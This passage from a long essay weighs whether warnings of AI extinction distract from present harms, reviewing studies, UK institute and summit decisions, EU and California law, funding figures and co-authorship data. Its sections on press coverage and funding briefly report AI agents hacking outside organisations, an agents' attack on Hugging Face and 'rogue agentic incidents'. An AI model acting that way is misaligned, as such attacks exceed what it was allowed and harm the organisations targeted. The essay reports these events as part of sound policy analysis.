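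Gebru was talking mainly about motives and Buolamwini about effects. Whether a warning is sincere doesn't determine whether it crowds out other news. Commercial interests also don't all favor talk of extinction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, worried that speculative predictions would crowd out current problems, and a vice-president at Google co-wrote the most detailed version of the argument that such talk distracts from present harms.

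*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema in July 2023, argues that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms because attention and resources are finite. A government passes only so many laws a year, researchers can't consider every risk, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same risks. If governments make extinction one of their highest priorities, they will have less time for privacy, biased decisions and the effect of AI on workers. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which gets little money because it is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

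They also describe measures that might conflict with each other. Restricting the open release of AI models could help stop a dangerous system from spreading, but could also make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. If researchers had to fill in questionnaires about how their work might contribute to extinction, they might spend less time checking whether a model amplifies social biases. These examples are hypothetical, but they are the best part of the essay, because such conflicts could arise even if the public had unlimited attention.

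Richards and colleagues object to ranking existential risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they do not want research on it to stop, and they think most of the people raising the alarm are sincere. Jecker, Atuire, Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues (2024) reach a similarly moderate conclusion in *AI and the falling sky*, published in a journal of medical ethics. They argue that headlines about existential risk draw attention from current harms, AI's benefits and catastrophes unrelated to AI. They propose a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns, which presupposes that people can attend to both.

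### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues, who also examined the Argument from Human Frailty, reconstruct the distraction argument from articles and interviews in the popular media. In their version it has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation;
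- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from addressing the real harm AI causes today. The conclusion is that it does distract them. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

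Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings of extinction caused this growth, and a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors and alarmed other people. More investment could also pay for work on current problems.

Technology executives are prominent in the policy debate, but academics, politicians and people from civil society signed the extinction statement too. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also greatly influenced debates about their products, usually while playing down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues therefore think power and money explain the executives' prominence better than talk of extinction does. They accept that executives who lobby for self-regulation could distract people from current harms.

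They find little sign that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That summer, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Neither case is very strong evidence, because a company in the middle of a scandal has to talk about it, whatever the company prefers to discuss with legislators at other times.

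Their evidence about politicians is better. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. The main counterexample is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, just as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than local air pollution. This explains the organisers' choice, but people working on present harms may still have lost something by it.

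They conclude that the claims are "largely unsupported", although they allow for some distraction. For example, someone worried about current harms might want developers to remove biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that useless.

Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter of March 2023. He therefore has a stake in the answer, though readers can check each step of the reasoning. A bigger problem is that most of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, so the order no longer shows what the American government pays attention to.

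The reconstruction also makes the argument easier to reject than it should be. The first premise lists four effects, but a critic needs only one of them to distract people. The list also omits the mechanism that Richards and colleagues describe, in which people with limited time copy one another's priorities. Swoboda and colleagues address this mechanism only by replying that attention and resources "are not always zero-sum", which is true but doesn't establish how often they are.

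### How a smaller share can mean more attention

A simple model shows what the two sides would have to establish. Attention to present harms equals total attention to AI multiplied by the share that present harms receive:

attention to present harms = total attention × share

Suppose AI starts with 100 units of attention, 80% of which goes to present harms. Warnings of extinction then increase the total and take up a larger share of it. All the numbers in the table are invented.

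| Situation | Total attention to AI | Share for present harms | Attention to present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warnings | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| The warnings bring in many new people | 150 | 60% | 90 |
| The warnings bring in few new people | 120 | 60% | 72 |
| No warnings, but a popular new chatbot | 140 | 80% | 112 |

If the share of attention going to present harms falls from 80% to 60%, total attention must grow by at least a third, from 100 to about 133, for present harms to receive as much as before. Critics may be right that the share has fallen, and defenders that the total has risen, but neither fact alone shows whether attention to present harms has increased or decreased.

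The last row shows a problem with comparing attention before and after the warnings. ChatGPT came out a few months before the open letter and would have made people more interested in AI anyway. If attention to present harms rose from 80 to 90 but would have reached 112 without the warnings, the warnings reduced it by 22 units even though it grew. To measure the distraction, a researcher has to estimate how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings.

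Swoboda and colleagues take indicators from a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who looked at policy, search trends and the funding of AI ethics organisations. Google searches for such organisations, and for topics like algorithmic bias, mostly held steady or rose after the spring of 2023. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, so the annual amount rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. The annual amount for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, rose from about $110,000 to $440,000.

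These figures show that warnings of extinction did not quickly cause AI ethics to lose much of its funding or public interest. The warnings could still have caused a smaller loss, because searches and grants might have grown faster without them. Foundations can also take many months to approve a grant, so a decision announced in August may reflect priorities from before the open letter.

### Three experiments on readers

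An experiment avoids the problem because it has a comparison group. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups saw headlines about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, mainly on whether AI would or could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and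 how significant its impact would be if it happened.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how the headlines affected those ratings.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
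|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data, and anyone who tests that many will probably get a few striking results by luck, so they raised the P-values to compensate.

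Six of the seven effects are positive, though only one is statistically reliable. The negative effect is on the impact rating in the second study. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points out of ten lower, and the adjusted P-value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold. This is the best evidence for distraction in the three experiments, but the article's title does not reflect it. The effect did not reappear in the third study, which was larger and had participants rate every statement about each kind of risk instead of one picked at random. Judging from the unadjusted P-value, the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a large fall looks unlikely but a small one is still possible.

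The impact question may not have worked well in any case. In the third study, participants rated existential risks, immediate risks and AI's benefits as having about the same impact. Anyone who seriously imagined the end of humanity would presumably have rated its impact higher than that of biased software. Perhaps participants considered all the outcomes so important that they rated them all near the top of the scale, or did not take the existential ones literally.

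Participants were clearly more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones when judging capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against one version of the distraction argument, in which readers of alarming articles stop worrying about discrimination or losing their jobs.

These experiments are weaker evidence about attention. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could rate every risk highly, whereas a legislator with limited time has to choose among them. The experiments also tested a few headlines on people who had already lived through a year of extinction warnings. If those warnings had changed people's priorities in 2023, they would have done so in the control group too, and comparing the groups would not show the effect.

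In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release about the study, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems, which is a fair summary. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the same study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments can't support this stronger conclusion because they did not observe editors, funders or legislators.

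### Which warnings make people act

Warnings of extinction are unlikely to crowd out much else if the public pays little attention to them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025.

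Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. This method forces people to choose between messages, unlike the rating scales in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. It also produces a lot of data, since each respondent saw a typical message three or four times.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and were worst or second-worst for most groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The method only ranks messages against one another, so the result does not show that warnings of extinction have no effect. People who find a message compelling in a survey may also never write to their representative.

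The researchers have an interest in this result. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper argues for mobilising the public around everyday concerns to create political demand for measures against AI's risks, including catastrophic ones. A finding that messages about jobs and children persuade more people supports the campaign they recommend. But the researchers say that they, like others, were moved to action by "early warnings of mortal danger". They had no obvious reason to want that message to come last, which makes its low score a little more credible.

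Their plan also complicates the idea of two competing causes, because people who fear extinction would spend their money on publicity about jobs and children. Some people in AI ethics would welcome the help. Others might suspect that the campaigners will lose interest in workers once they get the rules they want for advanced AI.

Public indifference does not determine what governments do, however. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when voters care little about an issue, elites and institutions have more influence on policy than public opinion does. AI is such an issue, since only about half a percent of Americans in Gallup polls name AI or advances in technology as the country's most important problem. A few officials who had read a lot about extinction could therefore change a government's priorities even if public opinion stayed the same. Neither the experiments nor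 the message test addresses Buolamwini's complaint, which was about money and legislators. The relevant evidence is in budgets and official mandates, and it is mixed.

### A resignation and a hacking incident

Press attention is also limited, since an editor has only so many reporters. In an October 2026 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the coverage of two events. The news that swarms of AI agents had hacked outside organisations over the summer led to "a smattering of headlines". Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the hacks received "orders of magnitude" less attention than his resignation.

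They think the media elevate existential risk over better-grounded concerns. They suggest the hacks got so little coverage because hacking is in the news every day and, this time, no ordinary people were known to have been harmed. Extinction is a more visceral subject, and many safety researchers were eager to talk to reporters as soon as there was an event to discuss.

The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence for the distraction argument. First, the hacks came before the resignation, so a resignation in September can't explain why reporters ignored them in July and August. Second, safety researchers were also frustrated that the hacks had not made a bigger impression. AI agents escaping their developers' control is among their main worries, so this was not a simple case of extinction drawing attention from a concern of AI ethics. The comparison does suggest that a dramatic prediction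 can attract far more coverage than a real event.

Other evidence suggests that extinction does not usually dominate the news. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news articles with research papers on AI risks and finds that the press concentrates more on tangible harms, such as misuse, misinformation, and economic and environmental damage. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites OECD work that found increasing coverage of synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, fraud and disruption to jobs. Both papers appeared before Coxon resigned, and averages over many months can hide a few weeks when one story dominates.

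Researchers could start testing Narayanan and Kapoor's claim by counting newspaper articles. "Orders of magnitude" means at least a hundredfold difference, so a fixed set of newspapers that ran 50 articles about the hacks should have run at least 5,000 about Coxon's resignation. To check for distraction, researchers could count the same newspapers' weekly articles on bias, child safety and job losses before and after he resigned. If the newspapers that covered him most cut their coverage of these subjects more than the others did, that would be evidence of distraction. If those newspapers also later investigated the hacks, his warning would have drawn attention to a present problem.

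### When a shift of attention is a distraction

Even if talk of extinction were confirmed to draw attention from present harms, that would not show that anything had gone wrong, because extinction may be the more urgent problem. In the third row of the earlier table, attention to present harms falls from 80 to 72 while attention to existential risk rises from 20 to 48. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten might think this an improvement, while someone who puts it at one in a billion would call it a waste.

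People who call talk of extinction a "distraction" are therefore assuming an answer to how serious the risk is. Richards and colleagues recognise this and spend much of their essay arguing that extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely. They point out, for example, that AI depends on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive until machines could do all of that work. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) likewise recommends governing harms that are "already demonstrably present", on the grounds that none of the developments needed for a catastrophe had happened by the end of 2025. The agents' attack on Hugging Face seven months later makes that claim harder to defend as it stands, although those agents were far from superintelligent.

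Price, a philosopher who co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, gives the best reply to critics who want to set the subject aside. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He compares the *Nature* editorial to NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. He doubts that the editors had the expertise to be sure the danger was smaller than that.

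Richards and colleagues had already objected that this kind of reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, which holds that hell is so terrible that people should devote their lives to religion however unlikely it is to exist. Price answers that the experts who are worried don't put the probability near zero. His principle is a good reason for some people to work on the risk, but it doesn't determine how many should. Existential risk can deserve more attention than *Nature*'s editors wanted to give it and still get too much news coverage.

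Better estimates of the risk of extinction would not end the dispute for everybody. A critic who sees AI mainly as a tool of oppression may think the public debate should centre on who controls AI, however likely extinction turns out to be.

### Do present harms crowd out catastrophic risk?

The reverse claim is that concern about present harms takes attention away from catastrophic risk. Few people on the safety side make it publicly, as Häggström found when he looked for examples. In the summer of 2023, Brauner and Chan, two doctoral students working on AI safety, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that people should also discuss present harms, because dealing with them could help prevent extinction. Still, the reverse claim is no less plausible than the original, since legislators who have just passed three laws on deepfakes, for example, may feel that they have done enough about AI that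 year.

Richards and colleagues write that prioritising existential risk may impair people's ability to deal with known harms, and that "the converse is not true", because work on present problems, such as manipulation by AI systems, also helps to prevent later catastrophes. This is true of some work, but their premise that attention is finite implies that work on present harms can also draw attention from later risks. An official who spends a month on biased hiring software has a month less for anything else, including the control of advanced AI.

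Newsom's decisions in 2024 don't establish the reverse effect, that attention to present harms draws attention from catastrophic risk. He signed bills on fake content and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, but he gave other reasons for the veto and might well have made the same decision without the fake-content bills. He worried that the bill would burden California's AI companies and hold back innovation, and he thought it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models.

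The UK House of Lords is a more direct example of politicians giving catastrophic risk a lower priority. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said such concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although the Lords did not rule out catastrophe. The distraction argument may itself have drawn attention away from catastrophic risk, but that would be a mistake only if the Lords had underestimated the danger.

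Researchers could use existing data to test the reverse claim, that talk of present harms makes people less concerned about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group only headlines about immediate risks, and their data are public. As with the original claim, the result would apply to readers and not to governments.

Governments also neglect catastrophic risks for reasons unrelated to AI ethics. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of pandemics. In 2019, a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, but governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is because voters reward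 politicians for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. If they are right, work on catastrophic risks from AI would struggle to get funding even if nobody raised concerns about present harms such as biased algorithms.

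## How the split shows in funding and government programmes

Official agendas and budgets are better evidence of competition than surveys of readers, because they show what officials chose when they could not do everything. Britain is the most useful case because its government published its reasons for holding a summit on AI safety, setting up an institute for the subject and later narrowing the institute's work.

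### The agenda at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak's government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) announced a focus on "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of the time. It named two kinds of risk: misuse, for example in a biological attack or cyberattack, and loss of control. The government said it did not mean to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but thought existing international bodies and national governments were best placed to deal with them.

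Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners criticised it in an open letter to Sunak (Cantwell-Corn 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). Cantwell-Corn's group, Connected by Data, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, and the signatories included Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute. They complained that the summit focused too much on "remote" existential risks while algorithms were already firing people and profiling loan applicants unfairly. They also objected to the guest list, saying that it gave the companies that built frontier systems a say in the rules and "marginalised" the workers and communities most affected by AI.

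These complaints need different remedies. The government could have answered the first by adding sessions on bias without changing the guest list. The second would have applied even to a summit only about loss of control, since companies have a commercial interest in those rules too. The signatories still wanted governments to consider the future, and argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued something close to this from the long-term side.

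The summit did address bias. The UK government had promised discussions of bias, crime and election disruption in *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Its discussion paper for the summit had about three pages on societal harms, including a section on bias and fairness, and about three on misuse. The countries present signed the Bletchley Declaration, which lists fairness, privacy and the mitigation of bias among "critically important" issues. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as risks at the frontier.

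But the new commitments were mostly about frontier models. Governments and companies agreed on a plan to test the next generation of models before release, and the countries backed a scientific report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on frontier AI. On human rights and discrimination, participants mostly pointed to work elsewhere, such as the Council of Europe's negotiations on an AI treaty.

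The two sets of issues therefore competed for space at the Bletchley Park summit itself, which had two days and about 150 seats, and most of the time went to frontier risks. Showing that the summit also set back work on present harms elsewhere would require evidence that it left regulators or the Council of Europe with fewer staff, less money or less political support.

### From safety institute to security institute

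Sunak's government also used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models. Its remit was broad at first. The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised research on "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four priorities for early tests, including societal impacts such as biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination. It also suggested that the institute might develop ways to check training data for bias. The following year the government announced £8.5 million in research grants to broaden the remit further. *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* gives the example of research on how social media platforms could curb the spread of fake images.

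On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and quotes Kyle as saying that its work "won't change". Ten days later, in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

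The table compares the priorities for early tests in 2023 with the institute's position after it was renamed, as described in Kyle's announcement and the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*.

| Subject | Priorities for early tests, 2023 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Biased outputs and discrimination | Included | Outside the focus |
| Biological, chemical and cyber misuse | Included | Included |
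| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Not named, though cybercrime was | Included, with a new criminal misuse team |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Included | Included, as "human influence" |
| Loss of control | Included | Included, as "autonomous systems" |

Kyle was right about most of the rows. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start. But bias was in the plan in 2023 and had been dropped by 2025, so something does seem to have changed. It is unclear how much work was lost, because the ministers had written only that early tests would "likely" cover these areas, and a plan doesn't show how many people worked on bias.

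Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was among the outside experts who objected to the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) reports that the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the rebranding "disappointing".

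Kyle said in his defence that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that systems are trustworthy. This division of labour would be sensible if the other programmes could do the same job. But the institute's main advantage is that companies had agreed at Bletchley to let it test their models before release, and a programme that funds new ideas about fairness has no obvious way to get that early access.

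The government was separating security and crime from fairness, which is different from separating near-term from long-term harms. The announcement that excluded bias from the institute's work also gave it more work on fraud and child sexual abuse images, which are present harms by any definition, so fear of extinction does not explain the change. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, the UK government (2025) also justified the change as matching what the public expected of such an institute. Ministers may also have wanted to keep a technical body out of political arguments. Kyle told Parliament that the team's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias", and he mentioned bias together with freedom of speech, another subject on which voters disagree, but he did not say that avoiding political arguments was a reason for the change.

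The institute's own criteria are easier to defend. It gives priority to risks that meet three criteria: they could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, the most advanced AI makes them worse, and a government body is well placed to study them. Risks from the software that ProPublica examined in 2016 would not meet the second, because that software was far less advanced than the leading AI. But a bank or an employer can also use the most advanced models to sort applicants, and discrimination by those models could meet all three.

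### What the international report covers

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific report that countries commissioned at Bletchley, came out in January 2025. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) cite it as evidence that the split between the research communities has spread to policy. They write that such reports have focused heavily on technical control and existential risk while "largely neglecting" bias and fairness. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, by contrast, gives good guidance on fairness in their view but does not deal with long-term catastrophic risks.

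The January 2025 edition, the only one Roytburg and Miller cite, does not support this description. Its chapter on malfunctions has a section on bias, between the sections on reliability and loss of control, and its chapter on systemic risks covers privacy and the labour market. Roytburg and Miller could still argue that bias gets too little space or is treated superficially, but they would have to compare the length and detail of the sections to show this. Their study examines who writes papers with whom and was not designed to make that comparison.

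Their criticism also came too early to apply to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Its contributors appear to come from more than one camp. They include Prunkl, who criticised the near-term and long-term labels; Kasirzadeh, who argued that social harms could add up to a catastrophe; Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the media give existential risk too much attention; and Hinton and Russell. The list is stronger evidence of cooperation than of broad coverage, because a mixed group can still produce a report with little about bias.

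How governments use the report may matter more than how many pages it devotes to each subject. In his statement about the renaming, Kyle cited the 2025 edition's warning that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The same edition also contains evidence about bias, but he was explaining why the institute would leave that subject to others.

### Laws in Brussels and Sacramento

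The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of concern. Companies that supply AI for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, have to examine their data for bias and ensure that people can oversee the system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale accidents and misuse. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, as planned.

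When the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready and that some countries had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities. These problems affect the general-purpose rules less, because the Commission enforces those itself and developers already have a code of practice to follow. The different dates therefore do not necessarily mean that the EU put catastrophic risk ahead of discrimination.

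In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European firms also asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. Their lobbying may have helped to bring about the postponement, but unlike the missing standards, it can't explain why the EU delayed only the rules for high-risk uses. A job applicant whom biased software rejects in 2027 will still have to wait up to 16 months longer for the law's protection than the EU originally promised, but regulating frontier models doesn't appear to have caused that delay.

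In California, a single year's decisions can give a misleading picture of whether the state puts present or later harms first. Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of a bill on catastrophic risk might, on its own, suggest that present harms had crowded out later ones. In 2025 he signed a law that requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety frameworks, and vetoed a bill that would have restricted employers' use of AI to discipline and fire workers, which suggests the reverse. In September 2026 the state enacted bills on AI auditing and banned firing decisions made by AI alone.

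The 2026 laws are the best example of both sides making progress at once. Protecting workers from automated dismissal is one of the demands in the Bletchley letter, and auditors can look for discrimination, dangerous abilities or both. California's legislators pass hundreds of laws a year, so one AI law need not displace another, whereas the organisers at Bletchley had a fixed number of hours. But legislators' time is still limited, and a list of successful bills leaves out any they dropped to make room for them.

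### Counting the money

Public money for frontier safety has grown quickly in Britain. In October 2025, the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* announced £240 million for the AI Security Institute up to 2029/30. That is £60 million a year if the government spreads it evenly over four financial years. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and the equivalent American agency's at $10 million.

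A year later the government added £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also announces £165 million to protect against biological threats and £23 million over three years for an institute that studies AI's effects on jobs, productivity and living standards. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, puts the package at more than £700 million and classes over £415 million of it as AI security. Nothing on techUK's list is specifically for work on bias or discrimination. But the list covers new announcements, and a regulator that investigates discrimination would normally pay for such work from its general budget.

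Recent events help explain the emphasis on security. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, says the government acted amid growing concern about cyber risks, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Budget also provided £40 million for a unit to investigate "rogue agentic incidents" (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026), which were still a long-term concern in 2017.

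Industry pressure also played some part. techUK had asked for more money for the institute in its pre-Budget submission, and called the increase a "welcome win". This suggests that technology companies do not always want less attention to safety. It also fits the Bletchley signatories' suspicion that companies help decide which risks governments work on.

Foundations' announcements suggest that the ethics side isn't short of money everywhere. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on democracy, education, labour, culture and security. Earlier that year Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research. The two totals aren't directly comparable, as the table shows.

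| Source of money | Amount | Period | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, AI Security Institute | £240 million | To 2029/30 | One institute's budget |
| UK government, AI Security Institute | £120 million | Not stated in the announcement | An addition to that budget |
| UK government, AI Economics Institute | £23 million | Three years | An addition, for research on jobs and the economy |
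| UK government, research grants of 2024 | £8.5 million | One programme | Research on AI's effects on society |
| Humanity AI | $500 million | Five years | A pledge by ten foundations, over many subjects |
| Open Philanthropy | About $40 million | One call in 2025 | One funder's grants for technical research |

The five-year Humanity AI pledge averages $100 million a year, but this is hard to compare with Open Philanthropy's $40 million. Open Philanthropy made other grants for AI safety in the same year, and much of the Humanity AI money may go to schools, artists or newsrooms for work that few people would count as AI ethics research. The pledge may also include grants that the foundations would have made anyway.

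A total for each side would have other gaps. AI companies fund a lot of safety research internally and don't publish comparable budgets for it. Universities pay the salaries of many people who study fairness, and civil rights groups may take on a case about an algorithm without recording it as AI work. Some money could count toward either side. If the British government pays for research on fraud using AI, for example, the victims are people alive today, but the institute that does the research also studies loss of control. Any single ratio of safety money to ethics money depends on choices about what to count, and other reasonable choices could change it severalfold.

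Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show that one side had taken money from the other. Humanity AI and Open Philanthropy draw on different funders, and Krakovna made a similar observation in 2018. Grants to two leading ethics organisations also rose while warnings of extinction spread, according to Grunewald's figures from 2023. Competition is more likely within a single budget, such as the British Treasury's, where the same minister could have used part of the £120 million to test frontier models for bias. There is no sign that he took the money from existing work on discrimination.

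Of these decisions, the Bletchley agenda most clearly shows the two sides competing directly, while California's 2026 laws are the best example of both gaining. The AI Security Institute dropped bias when ministers redefined its job around crime and national security, and the EU's delay had more to do with unfinished standards and business pressure than with existential risk. People in AI ethics lost something from both of these changes, but probably would have even if safety researchers had been persuaded to talk less about extinction.

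## How far apart the researchers are: the co-authorship evidence

Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. They concluded in December 2025 that over 80% of collaborations stay within one field or the other, and that contact between the two fields depends on a handful of people. Their data show some separation, but probably less than that percentage suggests. The data don't support the claim that contact depends on so few people.

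### From 102,329 papers to 6,442

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI in general, five specialise in language processing, and three cover ethics, fairness and trustworthy machine learning.

They compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. The safety list includes "corrigibility" (a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off) but also everyday terms such as "testing". The ethics list includes "racial bias" and "copyright". Filtering by these keywords left 11,831 papers, many of them irrelevant. In a trial on 225 papers, the safety keywords had a false positive rate of 41% and the ethics keywords 56%. A language model therefore read each remaining title and abstract and judged whether the paper was mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. It kept 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.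 Two people checked 120 of its decisions, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113, so this step seems to have worked well.

Each paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matches. A paper that matches three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A paper that scores 1 counts as purely safety, one that scores 0 counts as purely ethics, and any other counts as mixed. Authors get a score the same way, from all their papers together. The network of authors includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

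| | Purely safety | Purely ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Fewer than a tenth of the papers are mixed, but 51% of authors are, so many of these authors must have written some papers on each side. If everyone picked topics at random, an author with two papers would have a 59% chance of being mixed, and an author with more papers would have a higher chance. The actual share is lower, so authors do specialise, but they are far from forming two closed groups.

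Counting by keyword may overstate how many people work on both subjects. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper about explaining loan decisions could count as mixed only because it uses both words. One such paper is enough for its authors to count as mixed too, whatever else they have written.

### How 73.5% and 68.2% can make 83.1%

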